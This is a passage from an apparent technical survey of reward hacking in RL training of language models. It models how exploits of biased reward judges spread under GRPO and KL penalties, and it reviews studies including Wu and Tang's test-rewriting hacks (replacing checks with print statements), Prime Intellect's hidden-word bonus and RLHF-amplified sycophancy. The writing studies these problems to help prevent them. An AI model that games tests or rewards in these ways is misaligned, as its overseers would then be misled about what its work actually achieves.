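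The plot cannot show very low prevalence, because the lowest value above zero in a batch of 128 outputs is 1/128, or log-odds of −4.8. A feature that climbs steadily from 0.01% will therefore look absent for many steps and then seem to appear suddenly. If we measure p0 on a large sample before training starts, and growth is roughly constant, we can extend the visible part of the line backwards to see where it meets p0. If that happens near step 0, steady growth is enough to explain the apparent jump. Meeting p0 at step 80 suggests that growth was delayed.

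### Waiting for the first exploit

Some delays are due to chance, because an update can't reinforce an answer that the policy hasn't written. The probability that a batch of n outputs contains at least one with the feature is 1 − (1 − p0)ⁿ. With p0 at 0.16%, as for "Tuesday" in the forest stories, and a batch of 128, the feature appears in about 19% of steps. At 0.001%, there is only a 12% chance that it appears at all in 100 steps. This may be why the policy never exploited two of the CHERRL biases, since Wang and colleagues suspect that the favoured features were too rare in those datasets.

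Once an exploit appears, GRPO can reinforce it strongly. If one answer in a group of 16 earns the bonus and the other 15 have identical scores, the advantage of the answer with the bonus is √15, or about 3.9.

On a log-odds plot, waiting appears as a stretch with no recorded cases, followed by growth that starts at a different step in each seed. The curves should have similar slopes after growth starts, so shifting them along the step axis should make them roughly coincide. Seeing this pattern requires more than one run.

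Researchers can also test for waiting by sampling more outputs per prompt. Deng and colleagues found that this could make hacking start earlier in their coding runs, and they suggest that larger samples are more likely to contain a rare hack. Their other results show that onset depends on more than discovery. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than one that hacked less, and the same starting policy had very different onsets when the researchers changed the learning rate or the order of the problems. One likely reason is that prompts affect one another. Deng and colleagues fit a model to their runs that tracks the log-odds of hacking separately for each prompt, and in this model reinforcing a hack on one prompt can raise the log-odds on others.

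### A skill threshold

A policy may try an exploit from the start and be bad at it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The policy could overwrite the function that tested its code, although no prompt suggested doing so. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. The runs went through three periods:

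- *Failure*, in roughly the first 10 steps. Many outputs rewrote the tests, but they put in new checks that the policy's own code couldn't pass.
- *Retreat*, from about step 10 to step 25. The policy turned to solving the problems honestly, with little success.
- *Rebound*, from about step 25. The policy went back to rewriting the tests and now replaced the checks with print statements, which always pass.

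The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its outputs on new problems when it could still overwrite the tests. When it couldn't, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without access to the test function. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in 78.9% of its outputs when it could overwrite the tests and solved 1.9% of the problems when it couldn't, compared with 6.8% when trained without access to the test function.

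We can fit this into the growth equations by letting α change during the run. If rewritten and honest answers compile equally often, the average reward for a rewrite exceeds that for an honest attempt by

3 × (share of rewrites that pass − share of honest solutions that pass).

The difference in expected reward between rewrites and honest solutions is negative while rewrites fail more often, so the log-odds of rewriting fall. When nearly every rewrite passes, the difference approaches 3 and the log-odds rise quickly. With a fixed α and only two kinds of answer, none of the equations produces a fall followed by a rise, so this pattern is easy to distinguish from an ordinary S-curve. Researchers have to count attempts as well as successes to see the pattern, because a plot of successful hacks alone would show low values and then a jump.

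It's less clear that the policy learned a new skill during the retreat. Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts taught it more about what would pass. But a few outputs may have used print statements from the beginning, and this version may have spread at an ordinary rate while the more common, failing version died out. Plotting the log-odds of print-based rewrites separately would help decide between the two explanations. A straight line from the first step would point to selection, and a sudden bend would point to learning.

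### When honest progress runs out

Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking mainly to a shortage of honest reward. To test this, they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update, at values from 50 down to 10 of the 256 outputs per step. With lower caps, both models retreated from hacking for less time and returned to it sooner. The caps are the stronger evidence because they reduced the influence of honest solutions without changing the problems.

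Prime Intellect found something similar when it changed how the visible task was scored. When the score was an average over the checks, so that the visible reward could improve gradually, the hidden word reached half of outputs at step 58 with nine rules and step 77 with seven. When the policy had to pass every check to earn anything, the visible reward stayed near zero and the word reached half of outputs by step 38. In two versions where the visible reward was at its maximum from the start, this happened at steps 47 and 51. The small differences are suggestive at best, since repeated runs can vary by more than the gap between 51 and 58.

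An extra rule against a known hack can backfire. When Prime Intellect banned words containing the letter "v", which include "silver", hacking became more likely, apparently because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible reward hit a low ceiling.

Prime Intellect explains these findings as competition for limited gradient signal, which goes to the hidden word when there is nothing to learn from the visible task. The GRPO equation gives a more specific reason why tasks that are too easy or too hard should have the same effect. In both cases nearly every answer gets the same visible score, so the standard deviation σ is small and dividing by it magnifies the bonus. With α = 0.5 and a prevalence of 1%, reducing σ from 0.2 to 0.05 makes the log-odds grow 2.9 times as fast. The constant-rate and plain-gradient equations don't predict this effect, because the true reward drops out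 of both when the feature is independent of quality.

In Wu and Tang's case, hacking competes more directly with honest solving. A policy can add "silver" to a good answer, but an output that replaces the tests earns no extra reward for also solving the problem, so every improvement in the honest solve rate reduces the advantage of the hack. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders, possibly because the later, harder problems produced few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

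On a log-odds plot, this cause should make the line steepen around the time the true reward levels off. A skill threshold can produce a similar bend, but the share of successful attempts should then rise at the same time. In Wu and Tang's runs, the true reward leveled off and the share of successful attempts rose at about step 25, so timing alone can't separate the two causes. The caps show that scarce honest reward hastened the rebound, but the policy also needed a rewrite that worked.

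## Bias strength

A bonus of α = 0.5 can dominate one training run and make no difference in another, so α alone doesn't measure the strength of a bias. The bonus's effect also depends on how much the true reward varies between answers, how heavily the run penalises movement away from the starting policy, and how much reward the policy can still gain by doing the task well.

### Adding a constant to every score

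Suppose a judge gives every answer five extra points. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, so rewards of 5.2, 5.5 and 5.8 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the policy learns the same thing. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because the extra points raise every policy's expected reward equally. The bonus for a biased feature also cancels out when every answer in a group has the feature. Even a very large bias therefore has no effect on training if it adds the same amount to every answer the policy writes.

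This argument assumes that each answer receives the constant exactly once. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment where this assumption fails. They trained an agent in Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot that earns reward at every time step until it falls or time runs out. After a million steps of training on the true reward, they subtracted 1 from the reward at each step. Over four lengths of further training, with five seeds each, the average true return ended 30% to 42% lower.

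The likely reason is that longer episodes lose more reward. For example, the subtraction reduces a fast run that earns 1,400 in 400 steps to 1,000, and a careful run that earns 1,900 in 1,000 steps to 900. This reverses their ranking, so falling early reduces the agent's total reward less than it should. The problem doesn't affect a language model that receives one score per answer, but it does affect an agent that receives a score at every step of a long task, because a constant would then reward or punish the length of the task.

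Zhang and colleagues compare the final returns with the same agents' returns before the shift, not with those of agents that kept training on the true reward, so some of the fall could come from continued training. Their second Hopper experiment suggests that continued training explains little of it. In that experiment, they kept the true reward but reversed the sign of each advantage with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.3, the change in returns ranged from a 1% rise to a 21% fall. Returns fell by 53% to 84% at 0.5, and by 89% to 98% at 0.7.

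These figures also show why we have to compare a bias with the signal it opposes. Reversing 30% of the advantages reduces the average signal to 40% of its original strength. At 50% the average signal is zero, and at 70% it points the wrong way.

### The spread of the true reward

For GRPO, a natural unit for the bonus is σ, the standard deviation of the true reward within a group. If σ is 0.2, a bonus of 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations. If the judge scores out of 100 and σ is 20, the same bonus is only 0.025 standard deviations and will barely affect the updates.

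Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are sums of several parts. When the parts are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one part and the GRPO advantage equals that part's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For a planted bias this gives

correlation = α√(p(1 − p)) / √(σ² + α²p(1 − p)).

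With σ = 0.2 and a prevalence of 1%, the correlation is 0.15 for a bonus of 0.3, 0.24 for 0.5 and 0.45 for 1.0. At a prevalence of 20%, it is 0.51 for a bonus of 0.3. A weak bias on a fairly common feature can thus influence the updates more than a strong bias on a rare one.

Their translation experiments show the effect a difference in spread can have. They trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using the unweighted sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. In their training curves, readability varied more between outputs than accuracy did. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and still received a Japanese readability score of 0.99.

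Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward separately before adding them. This protects a useful reward with a small spread, but it also removes α from the calculation. If the bonus is a separate reward, its correlation with the advantage becomes about 0.71 whatever its size, compared with 0.15 for the weakest bonus above, so the method would turn a weak bias into a strong one. This can't happen to a bias within a single judge's score, because there is no separate part to standardise.

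### Where a KL penalty stops the feature

The spread of the true reward affects how fast a feature grows. A KL penalty can also limit how far it grows, and we can calculate the end point exactly for the standard form of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best trades off reward against this penalty. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

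(starting probability) × exp(reward / β).

The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Now let the reward be the true reward plus α for answers with the feature. If the feature is independent of quality under the starting policy, the average of exp(true reward / β) is the same number, M, for answers with and without it. The total weight of the answers is then

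- with the feature: p0 × M × exp(α/β);
- without the feature: (1 − p0) × M.

M cancels when we divide the first by the second, which leaves

p / (1 − p) = [p0 / (1 − p0)] × exp(α/β).

Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of p = log-odds of p0 + α/β.

The bonus therefore moves the final log-odds by α/β, whatever the starting prevalence. For a feature that starts in 1% of answers, the final prevalences are:

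| β | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 11% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For the feature's rate to reach 50%, the bonus must be β ln((1 − p0)/p0), which is 4.6β for a feature that starts at 1% and 6.9β for one that starts at 0.1%. Bias strength strongly affects the final rate only when α is a few times larger than β. When α is well below that range, the penalty keeps the feature near its starting rate, and when α is well above it, the policy exploits the feature almost totally regardless of the exact bonus.

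Practical penalties are often far below it. Deng and colleagues used a β of 0.001 by default and 0.01 in some runs. At 0.01, a bonus of 0.3 adds 30 to the log-odds, which would take a feature from one answer in a trillion to 91% of answers. With a penalty this small, the formula predicts that α affects when exploitation happens but not whether it eventually does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, for pass-or-fail rewards, any advantage in reward eventually dominates when β is small, however far the policy has to move. It also predicts that real models will tend to collapse onto a few successful outputs, whereas the formula preserves the relative frequencies of equally rewarded answers.

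The formula needs care when the training method is GRPO. The first problem is that GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.2, a bonus of 0.3 acts like a bonus of 1.5, so a β of 0.1 restrains it no more than a β of 0.02 would without the division. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the division also makes GRPO's objective a non-linear function of the expected reward, while the usual derivation assumes a linear one.

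GRPO's penalty also differs from the one in the formula. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), it acts essentially as the reverse divergence once the policy has settled, which means that the average runs over the starting policy's answers instead of the current policy's. If all answers have the same true reward and we leave out the division by the standard deviation, the end point then satisfies

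α = β(p − p0) / [p(1 − p)].

With p0 = 1% and β = 0.1, bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 lead to end points of 67%, 80% and 90%, compared with 17%, 60% and 99.6% under the simple formula. A larger bonus still leads to a higher end point, but the simple formula is too inaccurate to predict where a GRPO run will level off.

### Three bonuses in CHERRL

Wang and colleagues tested bias strength most directly, running two of their CHERRL settings with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. One setting was the lexical bias on HealthBench, which rewards a closing phrase such as "feel free to ask". The table gives the step at which prevalence first reached each level.

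| α | 20% | 40% | 60% | Steps from 20% to 60% | Published onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 151 | 168 | 29 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 103 | 111 | 18 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 91 | 100 | 20 | 70 |

A larger bonus led to earlier exploitation, but with diminishing returns. Exploitation reached the 20% level after 139 steps at α = 0.3, 93 at 0.5 and 80 at 1.0. If the log-odds grew at a rate proportional to α, the last two runs would have taken 83 and 42 steps. With a fixed start-up delay fitted to the first two runs, the prediction for 1.0 is still only 59 steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a better explanation, since it weakens the effect of increasing an already large bonus.

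Some of the difference may come from how CHERRL counts the behaviour. The earlier example of high-scoring answers showed that the same behaviour can look twice as common at α = 1.0 as at α = 0.3. Prevalence took only 10 to 12 steps to double from 20% to 40% here, so a twofold error could explain much of the 13-step difference between the two larger bonuses, but not the 46-step difference between the two smaller ones.

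The second setting was the format bias on VerInstruct, which rewards a three-part structure. Its prevalence rose so slowly and unevenly that Wang and colleagues smoothed the curve and used lower levels:

| α | 20% | 25% | 30% | Published onset | Range of candidate onsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 171 | 227 | 311 | 316 | 316 to beyond 360 |
| 0.5 | 171 | 224 | 311 | 301 | 301 to 443 |
| 1.0 | 169 | 218 | 312 | 262 | 262 to beyond 360 |

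The fixed gap threshold could account for the whole 54-step shift in the published onset. In all three runs, the published onset is the earliest candidate, which comes from the loosest pair of thresholds (a reward gap of 0.08 and a prevalence of 15%). Prevalence had passed 15% long before the onset, so the gap must have been the last condition met.

With bonuses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, the gap reaches 0.08 when the judge finds the feature in 8%, 16% and 27% of answers, respectively. If this share followed the same curve in every run, passing those levels at steps 262, 301 and 316, it would reproduce all three published onsets even though the bonus had no effect on learning.

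The three runs probably didn't follow exactly the same curve. If they had, the run with α = 0.5 would have met the strictest thresholds at around step 315, but it met them only at step 443. That made it slower than the run with the smaller bonus, so the discrepancy doesn't suggest that a larger bonus sped up learning.

The calculation also shows that CHERRL's two counts of the format feature differ. In the α = 0.5 run, a text-matching rule found the feature in 20% of high-scoring answers by step 171, but the judge found it in only about 16% of all answers at step 301. The rule accepts several loose three-part layouts, and the judge may require something stricter. If so, the prevalence figures describe the loose layouts, and the stricter version that earned the bonus may have spread at a different rate.

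The sweep also lacks a run with no bonus. Ordinary training on VerInstruct may encourage three-part answers on its own, in which case we would expect similar curves at every value of α. Wang and colleagues trained a policy without a planted bias for their benchmark comparison. Running the matching rule on that policy's outputs would show how much of the rise occurs without the bias.

#### Does the bonus change the ramp?

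Wang and colleagues conclude that the speed of the ramp is "virtually invariant" across bias strengths and is limited by how hard it is for the policy to produce the feature. The format runs fit this conclusion, taking 140, 140 and 143 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

The lexical runs are less clear. Their ramps took 29, 18 and 20 steps, so the two larger bonuses shortened the ramp by about a third. They cut the time taken to reach 20% by similar amounts, 33% at α = 0.5 and 42% at α = 1.0. Almost all of the difference in ramp length lies between 40% and 60%, where the run with the weakest bonus took 17 steps and the others took 8 and 9. Between 20% and 40%, the three runs took 12, 10 and 11 steps. A single short stall in the weakest run could have produced the whole effect, especially since Wang and colleagues didn't smooth these curves.

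The GRPO growth equation with σ = 0.2 predicts that a ramp of 29 steps at α = 0.3 would shorten to about 22 steps at 0.5 and 18 at 1.0. The measurements are within a few steps of that prediction, but they also fit a ramp that doesn't depend on α if one run was an outlier by chance. The claim of invariance therefore rests on the format bias, where the earlier part of the curve didn't respond to the bonus either.

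#### How much three runs can show

The sweep covers three bonuses and two biases, apparently with one run per combination, so variation between seeds could hide an effect of the bonus or be mistaken for one.

Suppose onsets in CHERRL vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 25% of their mean. A 33% difference, like the one between 139 and 93 steps, would then be twice its standard error with about five runs per bonus. The 14% difference between 93 and 80 steps would need about 26. For the lexical bias, it is reasonable to believe that onset came later with a bonus of 0.3 than with the two larger bonuses. There isn't enough evidence to say that it came earlier with 1.0 than with 0.5, or to estimate the shape of the relationship between bonus and onset.

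### Weak bonuses on hard problems

If a smaller bonus only delays exploitation, reducing the bonus is a poor defence in a long training run. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested this with bonuses below CHERRL's range. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and rewarded both correct answers and any final answer below zero, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. The weight on negative answers ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, with the rest on correctness, so the equivalent bonuses ranged from 0.11 to 1.0.

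In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, nearly all answers eventually became negative at every bias weight, though smaller weights delayed this. The share of correct answers fell to 2–3%, compared with 31% for a model trained on correctness alone. At the lowest weight, the four-billion-parameter model gave negative answers only 4% of the time and solved 61.6% of test problems within four attempts, close to the 63.4% it achieved when trained on correctness alone.

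A weight that is safe for one feature can be unsafe for another in the same model. When Li and colleagues used the same weight of 0.1 to reward the larger model for answers under 200 tokens, its average answer shrank to nine tokens, usually a bare guess, and it solved only 21.3% of problems within four attempts.

GRPO's standardisation helps explain why a small bonus can do so much damage, because the size of the bonus cancels when every answer in a group has the same true reward. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and exactly one is negative, the negative answer has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether α is 0.1 or 1.0.

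If two of the other answers are instead correct and earn a reward of 1, the negative answer's advantage is 1.29 when α is 1.0, but −0.38 when α is 0.1. With the smaller bonus, this wrong answer earns less than the group's average, so the update discourages it. The size of the bonus therefore matters only on problems that the policy sometimes solves.

This may be why the larger model coped better with a small bonus for negative answers, since it learned to solve more problems when trained on correctness alone. Before training, though, it solved only 7.6% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 14.0% for the smaller model.

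Even without standardisation, a trick that always earns α has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt that earns 1 with probability ρ whenever α is greater than ρ. A trick with a bonus of 0.11 therefore has the higher expected reward on any problem that the policy solves less than 11% of the time. When every attempt fails, methods that subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation keep the update in proportion to the bonus. Li and colleagues tested one such method, Dr. GRPO, with equal weights on the two rewards, and it also collapsed. Equal weights give a bonus of 1.0, so this result doesn't show whether Dr. GRPO would make a small bonus safer.

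The paper's solution is to give the second reward only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer then gains nothing from being negative, however large the bonus is, and both models stayed close to the accuracy they reached when rewarded for correctness alone. Developers can do this when they know which reward they trust and the other one arrives separately, but not when the bias is inside the judge they rely on.

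### Competition from the task

Negative answers are almost always wrong, so the policy in those experiments had to choose between the bonus and the task. Prime Intellect's hidden word can appear in a perfectly good answer, and the task still affected how fast it spread. The company kept the prompts and the weight on the hidden word fixed, and changed only how the rules produced the visible score:

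| Visible score | Level during training | Steps until half of outputs had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Among runs with the same nominal bonus, the slowest took twice as long as the fastest. In CHERRL's lexical runs, the strongest bonus was more than three times the weakest, but the run with the weakest took only 1.7 times as long to reach 20%. The features and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who knew only the size of a bonus would lack information that is at least as important.

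In the first three rows, the visible score hardly varied between answers, so dividing by the standard deviation would have magnified the bonus. Even without that division, the policy may learn the hidden word faster when there is no competing signal, because updates towards a better answer and towards the hidden word change the same parameters.

Neither explanation accounts for the last two rows. The policy with nine rules made more legitimate progress than the one with seven, raising the visible score by 0.28 rather than 0.18, but it also adopted the word sooner. The difference in timing could be chance. In a separate comparison of system prompts, Prime Intellect's run without a system prompt took 64 steps. If its settings matched those of the 58-step run, identical runs can differ by at least six steps.

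Prime Intellect's ban on words containing the letter "v" made hacking more likely, apparently by holding down the visible score, although the company gives no step count for this run. The hidden bonus word, "silver", also breaks the rule, but the penalty may be small. If ten rules count equally and the bonus is worth 0.5 in units of the visible score, breaking one rule lowers the visible score by 0.1, so an answer that adds "silver" still gains 0.4. Adding "silver" to an answer that already contains "have" or "every" brings no further penalty, because the answer already breaks the rule. If 70% of answers break the rule for other reasons, adding "silver" lowers the visible score by an average of only 0.03.

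A 0.5 penalty on the word "silver" itself would have cancelled the bonus in this example, but only someone who already knew about the bias could have written it.

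## Correlation between the biased feature and true quality

The growth equations so far mostly assume that the biased feature is equally common in good and bad answers. In practice, it may be more common in one than the other. If good medical answers tend to end with an offer of further help, training for quality makes that offer more common even without a bonus. If self-praise appears mostly in poor answers, training for quality counteracts a bonus for it.

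### Three correlations

Researchers use the word "correlation" for three quantities that can differ widely within one run.

*Proxy–true correlation* compares the total score with the true reward over all outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses it to define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the policy before training. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The paper found reward hacking in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in a language model. The two rewards correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after training on the proxy.

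A high correlation between the proxy reward and true quality does little to stop a policy from exploiting a rare feature. For a planted bias that is independent of quality, the correlation is σ / √(σ² + α²p(1 − p)). With σ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, this is 0.997 when 0.1% of answers have the feature, 0.97 at 1% and 0.62 at 50%. The judge therefore looks almost perfect at the start of training, when the feature is rare, and perfect once every answer has the feature, because all answers then get the same bonus.

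Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that a higher correlation allows a weaker penalty. They recommend measuring that movement with chi-squared divergence rather than KL divergence. The choice matters most for rare features. Raising a feature from 10% to 50% of answers gives a KL divergence of 0.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.8, while raising it from 0.1% to 50% gives 2.8 and 249. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work by optimising a pessimistic bound over all true rewards that fit a given correlation.

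*Entanglement at the start* is the association between the feature and true quality in the starting policy's answers. It doesn't depend on α, and it can be positive, negative or zero even when the proxy–true correlation is 0.97.

*Entanglement during training* is the same association after training has changed the outputs. How much it changes depends partly on how we measure it. Suppose quality is pass or fail, and each update multiplies the probability of passing answers by one factor and the probability of answers with the feature by another. The odds ratio between the feature and passing is

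[P(feature, pass) × P(no feature, fail)] / [P(feature, fail) × P(no feature, pass)].

Each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the odds ratio stays constant as the feature becomes more common, while an ordinary correlation coefficient would change. Keeping only the highest-scoring answers, however, shifts the association in the negative direction, because a mediocre answer can reach the top group only with the bonus.

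### When entanglement makes a feature spread

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a condition that covers both the bonus and entanglement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a *reward model*, which is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

They start from the policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty. For a given prompt, a behaviour becomes more common under this policy exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(reward/β) in the starting policy's answers. For a yes-or-no feature, let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over starting answers with the feature, and m₀ the average over those without it. Then

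final odds of the feature = starting odds × m₁/m₀,

so the feature spreads when m₁ is greater than m₀.

When optimisation is weak, β is large and exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, so only the average rewards matter. Let Δ be the average true reward of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it. A planted bonus adds α to the first average, and the condition becomes

α + Δ > 0.

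A bonus of 0.5 can spread a feature even if answers with it are 0.3 worse on average. With no bonus, a feature still spreads if its answers are 0.1 better. At the start of training, the sum of the bonus and the average quality difference replaces α in the constant-rate growth equation, so exploitation should be faster when entanglement is positive and slower when it is negative.

Under strong optimisation, a feature can become more common despite a low average reward if a few answers with it are excellent. Suppose that 90% of the answers with a feature earn a total reward of 0.4 and the other 10% earn 1.0, while every answer without it earns 0.5. The average with the feature is only 0.46. If the feature starts at 1%, a β of 1 lowers it to 0.98%, but a β of 0.1 raises it to 13%. Constant-rate growth produces the same sequence in a single run, because the policy after *t* steps is the best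 policy for β = 1/(ηt). The feature first becomes rarer as the many mediocre answers with it become less likely, then more common as the few excellent ones become more likely. Average entanglement at the start therefore predicts the first steps of a run better than the outcome.

To test the condition, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

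This is good evidence that a reward gap measured in advance can predict the direction of change. Best-of-N has no training steps, so the test doesn't show how long exploitation would take. The test also shows that the gap can change sign between prompts, which an average over all prompts would hide.

In the theory, the smallest penalty that stops a feature from spreading is β·ln(m₁/m₀), when this is positive. For a planted bias that is independent of quality, this penalty equals α and exactly cancels the bonus. For an entangled feature under weak optimisation, it is about α + Δ. If Δ is positive, the penalty also removes reward that the answers earned through real quality.

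### Odds ratios in CHERRL

Wang and colleagues tested whether entanglement affects the speed of exploitation. They used answers from the first 60 training steps, before any run had reached its onset, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They then divided the odds of the feature among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 20% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds ratio is (0.1/0.9) / (0.2/0.8) = 0.44. A ratio of 1 means no association.

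| Dataset | Biased feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always goes with an earlier onset. If the order of onsets were random, both groups of three runs would show this pattern one time in 36. Over all six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies discover biases sooner when the favoured feature is more strongly correlated with success, because training then reinforces the feature along with good answers.

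Much of the pattern comes from self-praise, which has the lowest ratio and the latest onset in both datasets. Without those two runs, the rank correlation is −0.4 over four points. Self-praise also differs from the other features in ways unrelated to entanglement. For example, it may be rarer at the start, whereas the lexical feature on VerInstruct already appeared in some answers before exploitation took hold. The comparison leaves out the two CHERRL runs in which the policy never exploited the bias, for which the paper gives no odds ratios. A high ratio in either run would count against the claim.

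The bias-strength sweep offers a further check, because it includes odds ratios for two of the features at each bonus:

| Feature | α | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Odds ratio, first 30 steps | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 316 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 301 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 262 |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 133 |
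| Lexical, HealthBench | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 91 |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 70 |

These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that the inverse relationship holds at every bonus. At bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format feature has the higher odds ratio and a much later onset. Over the first 30 steps, the format feature has the higher ratio at all three bonuses. Wang and colleagues could argue that odds ratios are comparable only within a dataset, but then the sweep can't test their claim, because it has only one feature per dataset.

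The sweep also gives a rough idea of the noise. The three runs for each feature presumably start from the same policy, so their early odds ratios should be close. Over 60 steps they range from 0.79 to 0.91 for the lexical feature and from 0.86 to 0.95 for the format. The 0.05 difference between these features in the main comparison is smaller than either range.

#### Effects of pooling

Pooling answers over a 60-step window can create an association that doesn't exist at any single step. Suppose a feature is independent of success at every step. In steps 1–30, 2% of answers have the feature and 30% succeed, and in steps 31–60, 20% have the feature and 50% succeed. The pooled odds ratio is 1.46, because both rates rose together. A feature can therefore have a high odds ratio because it spreads early. This is a particular concern for the tone bias, whose onset came only eight steps after the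 window closed.

Pooling across prompts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a policy praises itself in 20% of answers to hard prompts and 5% of answers to easy ones, and succeeds on 20% of the hard prompts and 80% of the easy ones. Even if self-praise is unrelated to success within each prompt, the pooled odds ratio is 0.42, lower than any in CHERRL. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so this pooled association would not cause the update to discourage self-praise. Calculating the ratio within prompts, on samples taken before training, would avoid both problems.

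#### Is the effect large enough?

Even if the odds ratios are accurate, they seem too close to 1 for reward alone to explain the delays. An odds ratio of 0.53 means the success rates of answers with and without the feature differ by at most 16 percentage points, as with 42% and 58%. If every success scored 1 and every failure 0, Δ would be −0.16 at the lowest, and α + Δ would be 0.34. The same calculation for VerInstruct's lexical feature gives at most 0.52. Its log-odds should grow about 1.5 times as fast as self-praise's, but its onset came 4.1 times as early. On HealthBench, the calculation gives a factor of 1.4 between tone and self-praise, but the onsets differ by a factor of 6.8.

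This is not a strict limit, because clean scores are not all 0 or 1, but most of the delay probably has another cause. Differences in rarity are an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues' explanation could also work in a way the odds ratio doesn't capture, because learning the task changes parameters that the biased feature also depends on.

### Hack bias and leakage

The growth formula in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, includes this effect of shared parameters. The formula is for a checker that rewards correct answers and hacks equally and never rejects a correct answer, with training that follows the exact gradient.

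Let *p* now be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let *z* be the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers. For correct answers (C), hacks (H) and rejected answers (N), let s_C, s_H and s_N be the directions of parameter change that raise the logarithm of each group's probability fastest. The derivation has four steps:

1. The gradient of *z* is s_H − s_C. Training moves the parameters along *g*, the gradient of the acceptance rate, so dz/dt = (s_H − s_C)·g. This dot product is positive when the update favours hacks over correct answers.
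2. The acceptance rate is the sum of the probabilities of correct answers and hacks, so g = p[(1 − q)s_C + q·s_H].
3. The probabilities of all three groups sum to 1, so any gain in acceptance is an equal loss in rejection. This lets us rewrite the update as g = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_C + q·s_H − s_N].
4. The terms in the bracket regroup as (s_C − s_N) + q(s_H − s_C).

Substituting this into the first step gives

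dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_C|²].

The term with *q* is the hack bias, which feeds on itself as long as the directions stay the same.

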